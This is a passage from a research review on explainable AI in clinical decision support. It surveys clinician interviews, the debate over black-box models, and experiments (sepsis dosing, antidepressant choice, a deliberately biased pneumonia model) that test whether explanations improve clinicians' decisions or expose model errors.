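| Which data it used, and from when | Allow for missing or outdated facts | Those where the clinician knows something the record leaves out |
| Which of the patient's facts moved the forecast | Check those facts at the bedside | Responding to an unexpected alert |
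| How certain the forecast is | Decide whether to gather more information first | Those that are hard to reverse |
| How the internal calculation runs | Find faults that affect many patients | Approving, repairing or replacing the model |

A nurse deciding whether to recheck a patient's pulse needs little more than the alert's track record, because checking a false alarm takes only a few minutes. A doctor who might start antibiotics has more reason to ask what influenced the forecast, since the cause could be a mistyped laboratory result. The internal calculation matters most to the people who choose and maintain the model. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed the asthma problem by reading a model's rules, before any doctor had used the forecasts on a patient. A doctor thinking of withholding a treatment needs to know the treatment effect, which none of these five kinds of information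 provides.

A forecast's certainty is easy to misunderstand, because a 20% risk already expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the patient. The 20% may itself be uncertain, for example because few patients in the model's training data resembled this one. Software could show this second uncertainty as a range, such as 15% to 25% for a common kind of patient and 5% to 50% for an unusual one. The forecast can still be wrong when the range is narrow.

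### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training. The researchers asked them to imagine an unexpected alert from a model. In the intensive care scenario, the alert was for a possible cardiac arrest within minutes. In the emergency scenario, the model gave a high-risk score to a patient who seemed generally well.

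Above all, the clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had driven the forecast. They could then compare those facts with their own reasoning and decide whether to go back to the bedside, order a test or intervene. They also expected an explanation to help them justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted some measure of certainty, and suggested that the software could report only highly certain forecasts to reduce the number of alerts. They would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it was less accurate, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They were less interested in the calculation itself. One senior intensive care clinician wanted to know the equation and its weights, but added that too much detail would not help.

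These clinicians were discussing hypothetical tools, and most already knew something about machine learning in medicine. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used a real tool, the sepsis alert TREWS, for at least six months at an American community hospital.

None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model behind TREWS. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did. Their limited understanding did not deter them, and they did not think understanding TREWS's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, listening to colleagues and reading about its development and testing. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the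 validation study resembled the ones they were treating. The Toronto clinicians had also said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients.

TREWS did offer explanations. Its screen listed the patient's measurements and starred those that mattered most to the alert, although busy clinicians had little time to explore such features. The system also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so a doctor could often confirm the problem by examining the patient. Confirming a warning is much harder when it comes before any symptoms. Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act on such an early warning, and the answers included clinical trial evidence and having seen a patient develop sepsis after someone dismissed the alert. Both are evidence of the model's results, which an explanation of its reasoning can't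 provide.

The study covered a single hospital where staff used the system unusually often, and some of the researchers had developed TREWS. It is good evidence that clinicians can accept a model they don't understand, but weak evidence of how often they will.

### When an explanation matters more

Some clinicians want an explanation mainly when the forecast contradicts them. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of software that forecasts viral failure, when treatment no longer controls the virus. The model was a random forest with explanations from LIME, but the risk levels shown were only illustrations. One participant would open the explanation if the software rated a patient high-risk and they considered the risk moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed with the rating.

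Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern, but their only evidence is that participant's comments. Some further support comes from interviews by Hassan and colleagues, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, in which clinical professionals thought explanations especially important when their judgement differed from the system's. Reading explanations only in these cases saves time, but if a wrong entry in the record leads the doctor and the model to the same wrong conclusion, the doctor will have no reason to open the explanation that might expose the error.

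Other participants in the HIV study wanted explanations to help them choose what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would work on that first. But LIME's weights, like SHAP's points, don't show causes. Helping with transport may well be worthwhile, but the reason for doing it has to come from other evidence.

Participants also cared about which data the model used. They considered housing, money and family support in their own predictions and expected the model to include them too. One wanted to see when details such as drug use had been recorded, because staff may not ask about them at every visit.

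The need for an explanation also depends on how complicated the decision is. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Six of the 14 said that complex patients or decisions called for more explanation. One nurse said that software that suggests a bed for a patient needs little justification, but software that diagnoses pneumonia needs more if the patient's symptoms could come from chronic lung disease.

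Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, and that everyone needs them less once a tool has proved reliable. Both ideas are plausible, but there is little evidence for either. Only two participants mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations. The interviews were about a prototype that nobody had used at work, so the researchers could not observe whether anyone's needs changed. Junior staff may also be the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong, so explanations could mislead them more easily than senior staff.

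In another part of the interviews, Rahman and colleagues showed participants two different explanations of the same warning. For one patient, the main factor in one explanation was the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm, while the other explanation did not list that sign. The participants were not very concerned, as long as the warning was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would consider it alongside everything else they knew. But the researchers used only correct warnings. On a real ward, staff don't know which warnings are correct, and a strange explanation could alert them to a false alarm or lead them to dismiss a real one.

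Urgency reduces how much information people can use. The Toronto clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but not in an emergency. Even an accurate explanation can waste time if it doesn't change what staff do, such as when a model highlights a patient's age but staff would do the same for a patient of any age. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how the developers of Sepsis Watch, another sepsis warning tool, replaced its numerical risk with three coloured categories to reduce the mental effort of using it. Rapid response nurses monitored the tool and gave emergency doctors their own assessment of the patient, so the doctors could question a colleague instead of studying a chart.

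Clinicians with more time can use more detail. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at a Danish online clinic tried a model that uses patients' questionnaires to suggest one of four treatments. They liked plots of the model's uncertainty, lists of evidence for and against each suggestion, and scores in a familiar format. Although they found these explanations helpful, they would trust the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards for patients at risk of suicide.

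### Should hospitals use models nobody can follow?

These studies record what clinicians want, which may differ from what helps their patients. Researchers disagree about whether a hospital should use a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, an image network's heat maps of the evidence for a husky and for a flute highlighted almost the same parts of a photograph.

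Rudin also points out that people often have to combine a model's risk estimate with facts it did not use. A doctor who can see that a short risk score leaves out housing can raise the estimate for a patient who has just become homeless. With a black box, it is hard to know whether the forecast already reflects homelessness through other data, such as missed appointments, so the doctor could easily count it twice or not at all.

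The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate, and patients could die from errors that a more accurate model would have avoided. Rudin replies that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and that there is often no significant difference when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. When she helped forecast failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results let the team find mistakes in their data, and correcting these improved the forecasts much more than changing the algorithm did. She argues that even models for images can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy.

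The studies of tabular data described earlier mostly support Rudin's argument, but it is weaker for ECGs and scans. She wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Forecasting death from ECGs that physicians had read as normal may be such a problem, because nobody has yet named the features an interpretable model would need to measure.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's doubts about explanations but are more willing to use black boxes. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased, or to give clinicians good grounds for trust. They would rather have developers test models rigorously, including on patients from other hospitals. In *Beware explanations from AI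 in health care*, Babic and colleagues also caution against requiring explanations. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they warn of "ersatz understanding", the false impression that one understands a model better after reading an explanation. People can easily make this mistake with heat maps, which don't show what the network detected.

Defenders of explanations reply that even imperfect ones can be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve clinicians' working knowledge of a system, make their joint decisions with it more accurate and help them justify their actions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also address the critics' objections in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Defenders have a good point that validation only shows how a model performs on groups of patients. A model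 can pass every test and still be wrong about a patient whose blood sample was mixed up with someone else's. An explanation that highlights an impossible potassium level could reveal the mistake.

The critics can answer that a plausible explanation may hide a mistake as easily as reveal one, and that experiments have to show which happens more often. Ghassemi and colleagues are writing about decisions for individual patients, so developers could still use explanations to look for faults across thousands of forecasts.

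A third position is that doctors have never had to understand how something works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They often can't fully explain their own judgements either. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, a hospital should approve a model for a specific task once tests show that it performs well. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, note that several authors have gone further and suggested that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal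 prejudice".

People who take this view can also blame the asthma problem on using a model for the wrong task, not on its opacity. A readable model might even encourage this kind of mistake, because a doctor who sees a weight for asthma may mistake it for a causal effect.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve care, because clinicians have to interpret its output and act on it. They argue that patients might do better with a less accurate model that their doctors understand. If so, a prejudice in favor of black boxes would cause deaths. The MARS-ED trial supports their first point, since an accurate forecast of death changed almost no treatment plans. It doesn't show that a more interpretable model would have changed more.

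The comparison with drugs has two more weaknesses. Regulators usually expect trials of a drug's effect on patients, while many forecasting models have only been tested for accuracy on past records. A model may also become less accurate when a hospital changes its record-keeping, which doesn't affect a drug's chemistry. Supporters of black-box models can accept both points and ask for trials and continued monitoring. A hospital could randomly assign wards to use either an accurate black-box model or a slightly less accurate interpretable one, and see which patients do better.

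How much interpretability clinicians need also depends on how autonomously the model acts. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. A clinician who can examine the patient and overrule the forecast provides some protection, but only if they can recognise when the forecast is wrong.

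### Why more trust is not the aim

Researchers have often judged explanations by whether they make clinicians trust a model more. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of this question published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as their form.

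That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one of those with no clear effect had only two physicians. One of the studies counted as showing an increase was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, which found that those who saw AI results as more explainable were more willing to trust and use them. Physicians who already liked the technology may have rated it more highly on everything, so the survey can't show that adding an explanation increases trust.

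The studies may not be measuring the same thing. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI among clinicians, patients and the public. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. A clinician can say a system seems trustworthy and still ignore its alerts, or follow the alerts out of habit without much confidence in them. Explanations are also only one possible influence on trust. Tun (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, identified eight themes in 27 studies, including transparency, training, ease of use, reliability and control over the tool.

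More trust in a model is good only if the model's advice is reliable. In a hypothetical example, a model gives advice on 100 patients and is right about 80. Without explanations, doctors follow 60% of both the right and the wrong advice. With persuasive explanations, they follow 90% of both.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
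| Persuasive explanations | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| Explanations that reveal errors | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 75 |

The persuasive explanations would probably score best in a survey, because doctors who see them follow the model most often. But those doctors are no better at telling good advice from bad. Doctors trust the model less overall when they see the explanations in the last row, but these would probably be better for patients, since they prevent 13 more mistakes and doctors follow only two fewer pieces of good advice.

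Two studies by Naiseh and colleagues in Rosenbacke et al.'s review suggest that real explanations can be closer to the persuasive kind. In interviews about cancer prescribing, some doctors and pharmacists skipped the explanations, while others misread them or used them to confirm what they already thought. In a later study, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

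None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. For a forecast, local validation provides much of the answer. If a model is well calibrated among a hospital's own patients, a doctor should treat a 20% risk as 20%, unless they know something important about the patient that isn't among the model's inputs. If only 7% of flagged patients go on to have the event, as with the opioid score, no explanation should persuade a doctor that a flagged patient will probably have it.

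## Do explanations improve decisions about risk and treatment?

An explanation improves decisions if clinicians who see it are right more often, catch more of the model's mistakes or work faster without losing accuracy, or if their patients do better. Clinicians may also trust, accept or agree with the model more, or be more satisfied with it, but that alone doesn't count as an improvement.

The CONCERN trial couldn't separate the effect of its explanations from that of its forecasts. To separate the two, researchers have to give two groups of clinicians the same forecast and explain it to only one group. They also need a way to tell who was right. They can check a forecast against what happened to the patient, but they can't check a treatment choice that way, so they either treat an expert panel's choice as correct or measure only how far the advice changed what doctors did.

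### Forecast and explanation tested together

In an early study, anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during operations better when they had a system that forecast these episodes and listed the factors behind each forecast. The episodes can develop quickly, and anaesthetists find them hard to predict. The system used gradient-boosted trees trained on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Its developers estimated that if anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of episodes, they could anticipate 30% with its help.

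That is an improvement in correctness, not just in opinion, but the anaesthetists received the risk and the explanation together, so the risk alone might have helped them just as much. The 30% is also an estimate of how many episodes they could foresee, and they might not be able to prevent all of those.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system, AICare, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare uses a neural network to forecast risk from a patient's successive visits. It shows clinicians how the risk has changed over time, which factors influenced it most and how the patient compares with others. A language model also writes a recommendation.

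The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare. Their accuracy stayed about the same, and they were not significantly faster. Senior clinicians took slightly longer, and they explored the data more actively than junior ones. Less effort is a benefit if accuracy holds up, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a small rise in errors. The extra confidence could be a problem, because clinicians who feel surer without being right more often may be less inclined to ask a colleague or order another test.

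### The same advice with and without an explanation

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the explanation much better. The researchers asked 32 physicians in Vienna to review the charts of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a final one. The physicians believed they were using two AI systems, only one of which explained itself. In fact, both showed the same predefined survival probability, and the researchers chose at random which version appeared.

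The main measure was weight on advice, the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the physician closed:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

Without an explanation, physicians' median weight on advice was 0.35, equivalent to moving an estimate from 40% to 47% after seeing advice of 60%. With an explanation, the median was 0.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Physicians ignored the advice completely in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway towards it.

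Across all cases, the median change was 4 percentage points, which could still affect a patient's care. The physicians' decisions about whom to admit to intensive care closely followed their final estimates. For a borderline patient, the published figures imply that a 4-point rise in estimated survival would increase the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

At least eight months later, Laxar and colleagues asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the other system 4. The explanation improved the physicians' opinion of the system but did not change how much they used its advice. However, it was a chart that mixed real factors with fictional ones and used randomly generated values, so we can't infer from it what a faithful explanation would do. The researchers also did not report whether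 the final estimates were more accurate than the first ones.

Explanations can increase acceptance of a system's advice if they are written in clinical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a system's advice, which gave the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a clinical explanation. Each form was used for six cases.

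The clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with the result alone or the SHAP chart. Those who accepted it more readily also tended to report more trust and satisfaction and to find the system easier to use. This is useful evidence about how to present advice known to be good, but a clinical explanation might make bad advice equally persuasive.

Two other experiments used the AI Clinician, a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care but isn't a neural network. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and, for each group, recommends the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) that it calculates would lead to the fewest deaths. Nobody knows the correct dose for most of these patients, so neither experiment could score doctors as right or wrong.

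In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed both treatments for 12 of 24 patients. The doctors saw only the clinical data for some patients, and for others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The table gives the average difference from the doses that doctors prescribed when they had only the data.

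| Added information | Difference in fluid | Difference in vasopressor | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 0.04 µg/kg a minute | 83 seconds |
| AI's doses | 90 ml an hour | 0.05 µg/kg a minute | 79 seconds |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 ml an hour | 0.05 µg/kg a minute | 83 seconds |

The AI's recommendations changed prescriptions significantly, but explaining them had no further effect. Doctors took 83 seconds with the explanation, the same as with only the data. The explanation may have been too weak to matter. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned group. This helps show why the model put the patient in that group, but not why the recommended dose should work. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

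On average, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. In Laxar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, physicians' ratings of how much the software had influenced them correlated strongly with their behaviour (0.81). Perhaps doctors can tell how much a recommendation affected them but not how much its explanation did.

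Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and watched 24 intensive care clinicians use it while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated four patients. They had no AI for the first, a written recommendation for the second, a written recommendation and a SHAP chart for the third, and a chart comparing five possible treatments for the fourth. The researchers chose cases in which the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

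Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone, and said it gave them more confidence. But they chose the same combination of treatments as the AI in about 42% of cases however its advice was presented, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice. With 24 decisions in each condition, that is a difference of about two decisions. Another weakness is that clinicians always saw the explanations after they had become more familiar with the system.

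In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, while twelve accepted parts of its advice, such as the fluids but not the vasopressor. One clinician rejected a recommendation because the SHAP chart gave no good reason why low blood urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart explained only how the model had grouped the patient, so it couldn't have given such a reason.

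Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a check of how the patient's circulation responded to having their legs raised. One said they would use such tests to settle a disagreement with the AI. That seems sensible, because the tests give new information about the patient, whereas a SHAP chart draws only on data the model already had.

### Were the decisions more correct?

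Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) and deliberately included wrong advice. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a poor one (0).

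Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation, which was correct in eight cases and wrong in four. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine learning models. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with an empty statement that the model used diagnosis codes, a list of four relevant features of the patient's history, or prescribing rules written by experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

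| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve scores, with or without an explanation. Wrong advice lowered scores, and the lowest score came when a list of the patient's features accompanied it. That score was significantly lower than with no advice, but not significantly lower than with wrong advice and no explanation. The experiment is good evidence that such a list doesn't protect clinicians from wrong advice, but only weak evidence that it makes them more likely to follow that advice. The prescribing rules might offer some protection, because a clinician can compare a rule with the recommended drug, but the difference in scores could also be due to chance.

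The overall effect depends on how often the model is right. This experiment had two correct recommendations for every wrong one. At that ratio, clinicians' average score works out at 0.362 when recommendations came without an explanation and 0.352 when they came with the list of features, both close to the 0.357 clinicians achieved alone. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, so clinicians missed most of the possible benefit and still made worse choices when the advice was wrong. They were about as confident with wrong advice as with none.

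One reason may be that Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model. This stopped clinicians from forming a general view of the models' accuracy, but it also kept them from learning when to rely on the advice. Clinicians who used the sepsis alert TREWS had learned this over several months.

In the most encouraging experiment, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases of type 2 diabetes, first on their own, then with a deep neural network's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and an explanation (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*). The stages were at least a week apart, and a panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

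| Help given | Average error | Close agreement with the panel | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | Not given here | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 81.9% | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 84.8% | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with the explained recommendation than with no help, and the gain was mostly among those with one to three years' experience. But the improvement from adding the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89 units, was not statistically significant. It was also small, given that most insulin pens deliver whole units. The clinicians saw the same cases under each condition, and the conditions came in the same order for everyone, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

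In ten further cases, He and colleagues kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation so that it no longer made medical sense. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors, so the clinicians were paying attention to the explanation's content. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and it is reasonable to lose confidence when an explanation makes no sense.

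He and colleagues had also adjusted the explanation method to fit medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin fell from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar then rose. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose. The researchers considered this wrong and added a constraint, after which the explanation showed the combination raising the dose. If the network really had lowered the dose for that reason, the new explanation would be more plausible but less faithful, and would hide a fault that a doctor needed to see.

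### Testing advice that could do harm

Experts who disagree about the best dose may still agree that a particular dose is dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment based on this idea. Doctors in a simulated intensive care unit assessed six patients with sepsis, examined a mannequin and gave a prescription to an experimenter playing the nurse. They were shown safe and unsafe recommendations from an AI, each with an explanation. In a pilot, doctors' judgements agreed with the researchers' safety ratings 93% of the time.

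*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also used six simulated cases. Physicians given identical information prescribed very different doses, and they changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, so an explanation that helped them recognise an unsafe dose could prevent serious harm. Researchers could test whether explanations help doctors reject unsafe doses by giving two randomly chosen groups the same unsafe recommendation, explaining it to only one group, and comparing how many doctors in each group prescribe it.

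### How strong is the evidence?

Most research on explanations can't detect benefits of this kind. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations for clinical decision support. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence in diagnoses, but often also increased mental effort or clashed with the way clinicians reason. More than 80% of the studies tested explanations added to a finished model, such as SHAP charts and heat maps, so there is much less evidence on whether interpretable models lead to better decisions.

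A study with a small sample can miss an important effect. Suppose clinicians make the right decision 80% of the time with a forecast alone and 85% of the time when it comes with an explanation. An experiment would need roughly 900 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 25 clinicians each judged ten cases per condition, they would make only 250 decisions in each. If the model were wrong in a fifth of cases, only 50 of those would test whether the explanation helped clinicians catch a mistake. If such a study found "no significant difference", explanations could still be improving decisions or making them worse by a meaningful amount.

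Many evaluations don't measure decisions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared three kinds of explanation for forecasts of which COVID-19 patients would need a hospital bed. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores from 3.6 to 4.6. The researchers warn that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. Such studies can help designers fix a confusing chart before they test whether it improves decisions.

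Clinicians may not agree on whether an explanation is correct. *TRIAGE* (2026) presents a language model that forecasts patients' risks and writes its reasons. Two clinicians rated 120 of these reasons, covering 30 patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.61 for helpfulness but only 0.11 for correctness. Agreement scores can be low because nearly all the ratings are similar, so 0.11 doesn't prove that the clinicians held opposite views. But the low score is a good reason not to rely on one or two experts to judge whether an explanation is correct.

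For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) selected 82 user studies from more than 13,000 search results. In the last round of selection, they rejected 84 of 274 papers on healthcare applications because they contained no evaluation with users. They note that research on explanations most often measures understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers still don't agree on how to define or measure them.

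The review also excluded 19 papers in which people simulated the AI's output. This keeps the focus on explanations that real software can produce, but it rules out designs like the one Jacobs and colleagues used, in which researchers control when the advice is wrong. A real, fairly accurate model makes few mistakes in a short experiment, so researchers who want to study mistakes have to select or create them. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Jacobs and colleagues and the intensive care simulations deliberately included harmful or wrong recommendations.

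No published randomised trial, or other comparison on working wards, appears to have given clinicians the same forecast with and without an explanation. This may be partly because researchers lack agreed methods. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found no standard framework for evaluating explanations in anaesthesia, where hospitals have adopted few of the forecasting models researchers have developed.

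Such a trial should be feasible at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, which has used He and colleagues' insulin system since December 2022. Doctors there click a button to see the reasons for a recommended dose. The hospital could remove that button in randomly chosen wards and compare dosing errors, time spent and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Because the results would include doctors who never clicked the button, they would show how much difference explanations make when busy doctors have to choose to open them. Experiments that show every participant the explanation can't measure this.

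## Do explanations improve diagnosis and expose a model's errors?

Researchers have tested explanations more thoroughly in diagnosis than in prescribing and risk scoring, where most experiments were small and few included wrong advice. In diagnosis, researchers can show hundreds of clinicians the same X-rays or photographs and check their answers against the correct ones. They can also deliberately build a model that makes errors and see which clinicians notice.

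The results apply only partly to forecasts. A doctor can check a model's diagnosis of pneumonia against the X-ray, but can't check a forecast of a 20% risk of death within 90 days at the bedside. Even the outcome won't show whether the forecast was right, because a patient with a 20% risk may live or die. Doctors can still spot some faults, such as a mistyped blood test or a model that relies on something irrelevant. But they have less to check a forecast against, so an explanation that fails to expose a wrong diagnosis will probably also fail to expose a wrong forecast.

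### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician saw up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't meet the body's needs. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was to have caused the problem.

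Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well.

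The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

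| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models harmed diagnosis far more than the standard model helped it. Heat maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it, but they did not come close to undoing all of it.

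The heat maps failed even though they seem to have correctly shown that the model was using the patient's bones. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the colour outside the lungs, realise that bones reveal a patient's age, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Many may not have known that such a fault was possible. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations, or that text might work better than images.

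Three biased cases are also very few in which to spot a pattern that a developer might notice across hundreds of heat maps.

### Most of the benefit comes from the prediction

A standard model raised accuracy by only 1.5 points more with heat maps than without them, and other imaging studies have found similarly small differences. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point increase from adding the heat map could have been due to chance.

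Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images without help, 65 with a neural network's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed which parts of the image resembled parts of earlier images, much as a sonographer might say that a fetus looks like others seen at 30 weeks.

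The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the network's estimate. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3, but this further drop was not significant. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimates. It is surprising that they didn't defer to it more, since they don't normally estimate age by eye.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant agreed with 49% of the network's estimates without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made bigger errors with explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants whose errors shrank did tend to say afterwards that the explanations had helped (a correlation of −0.74). In the sepsis prescribing experiment, by contrast, doctors' ratings of explanations were unrelated to how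 closely they followed the advice. Ten participants are too few to show which result is more typical.

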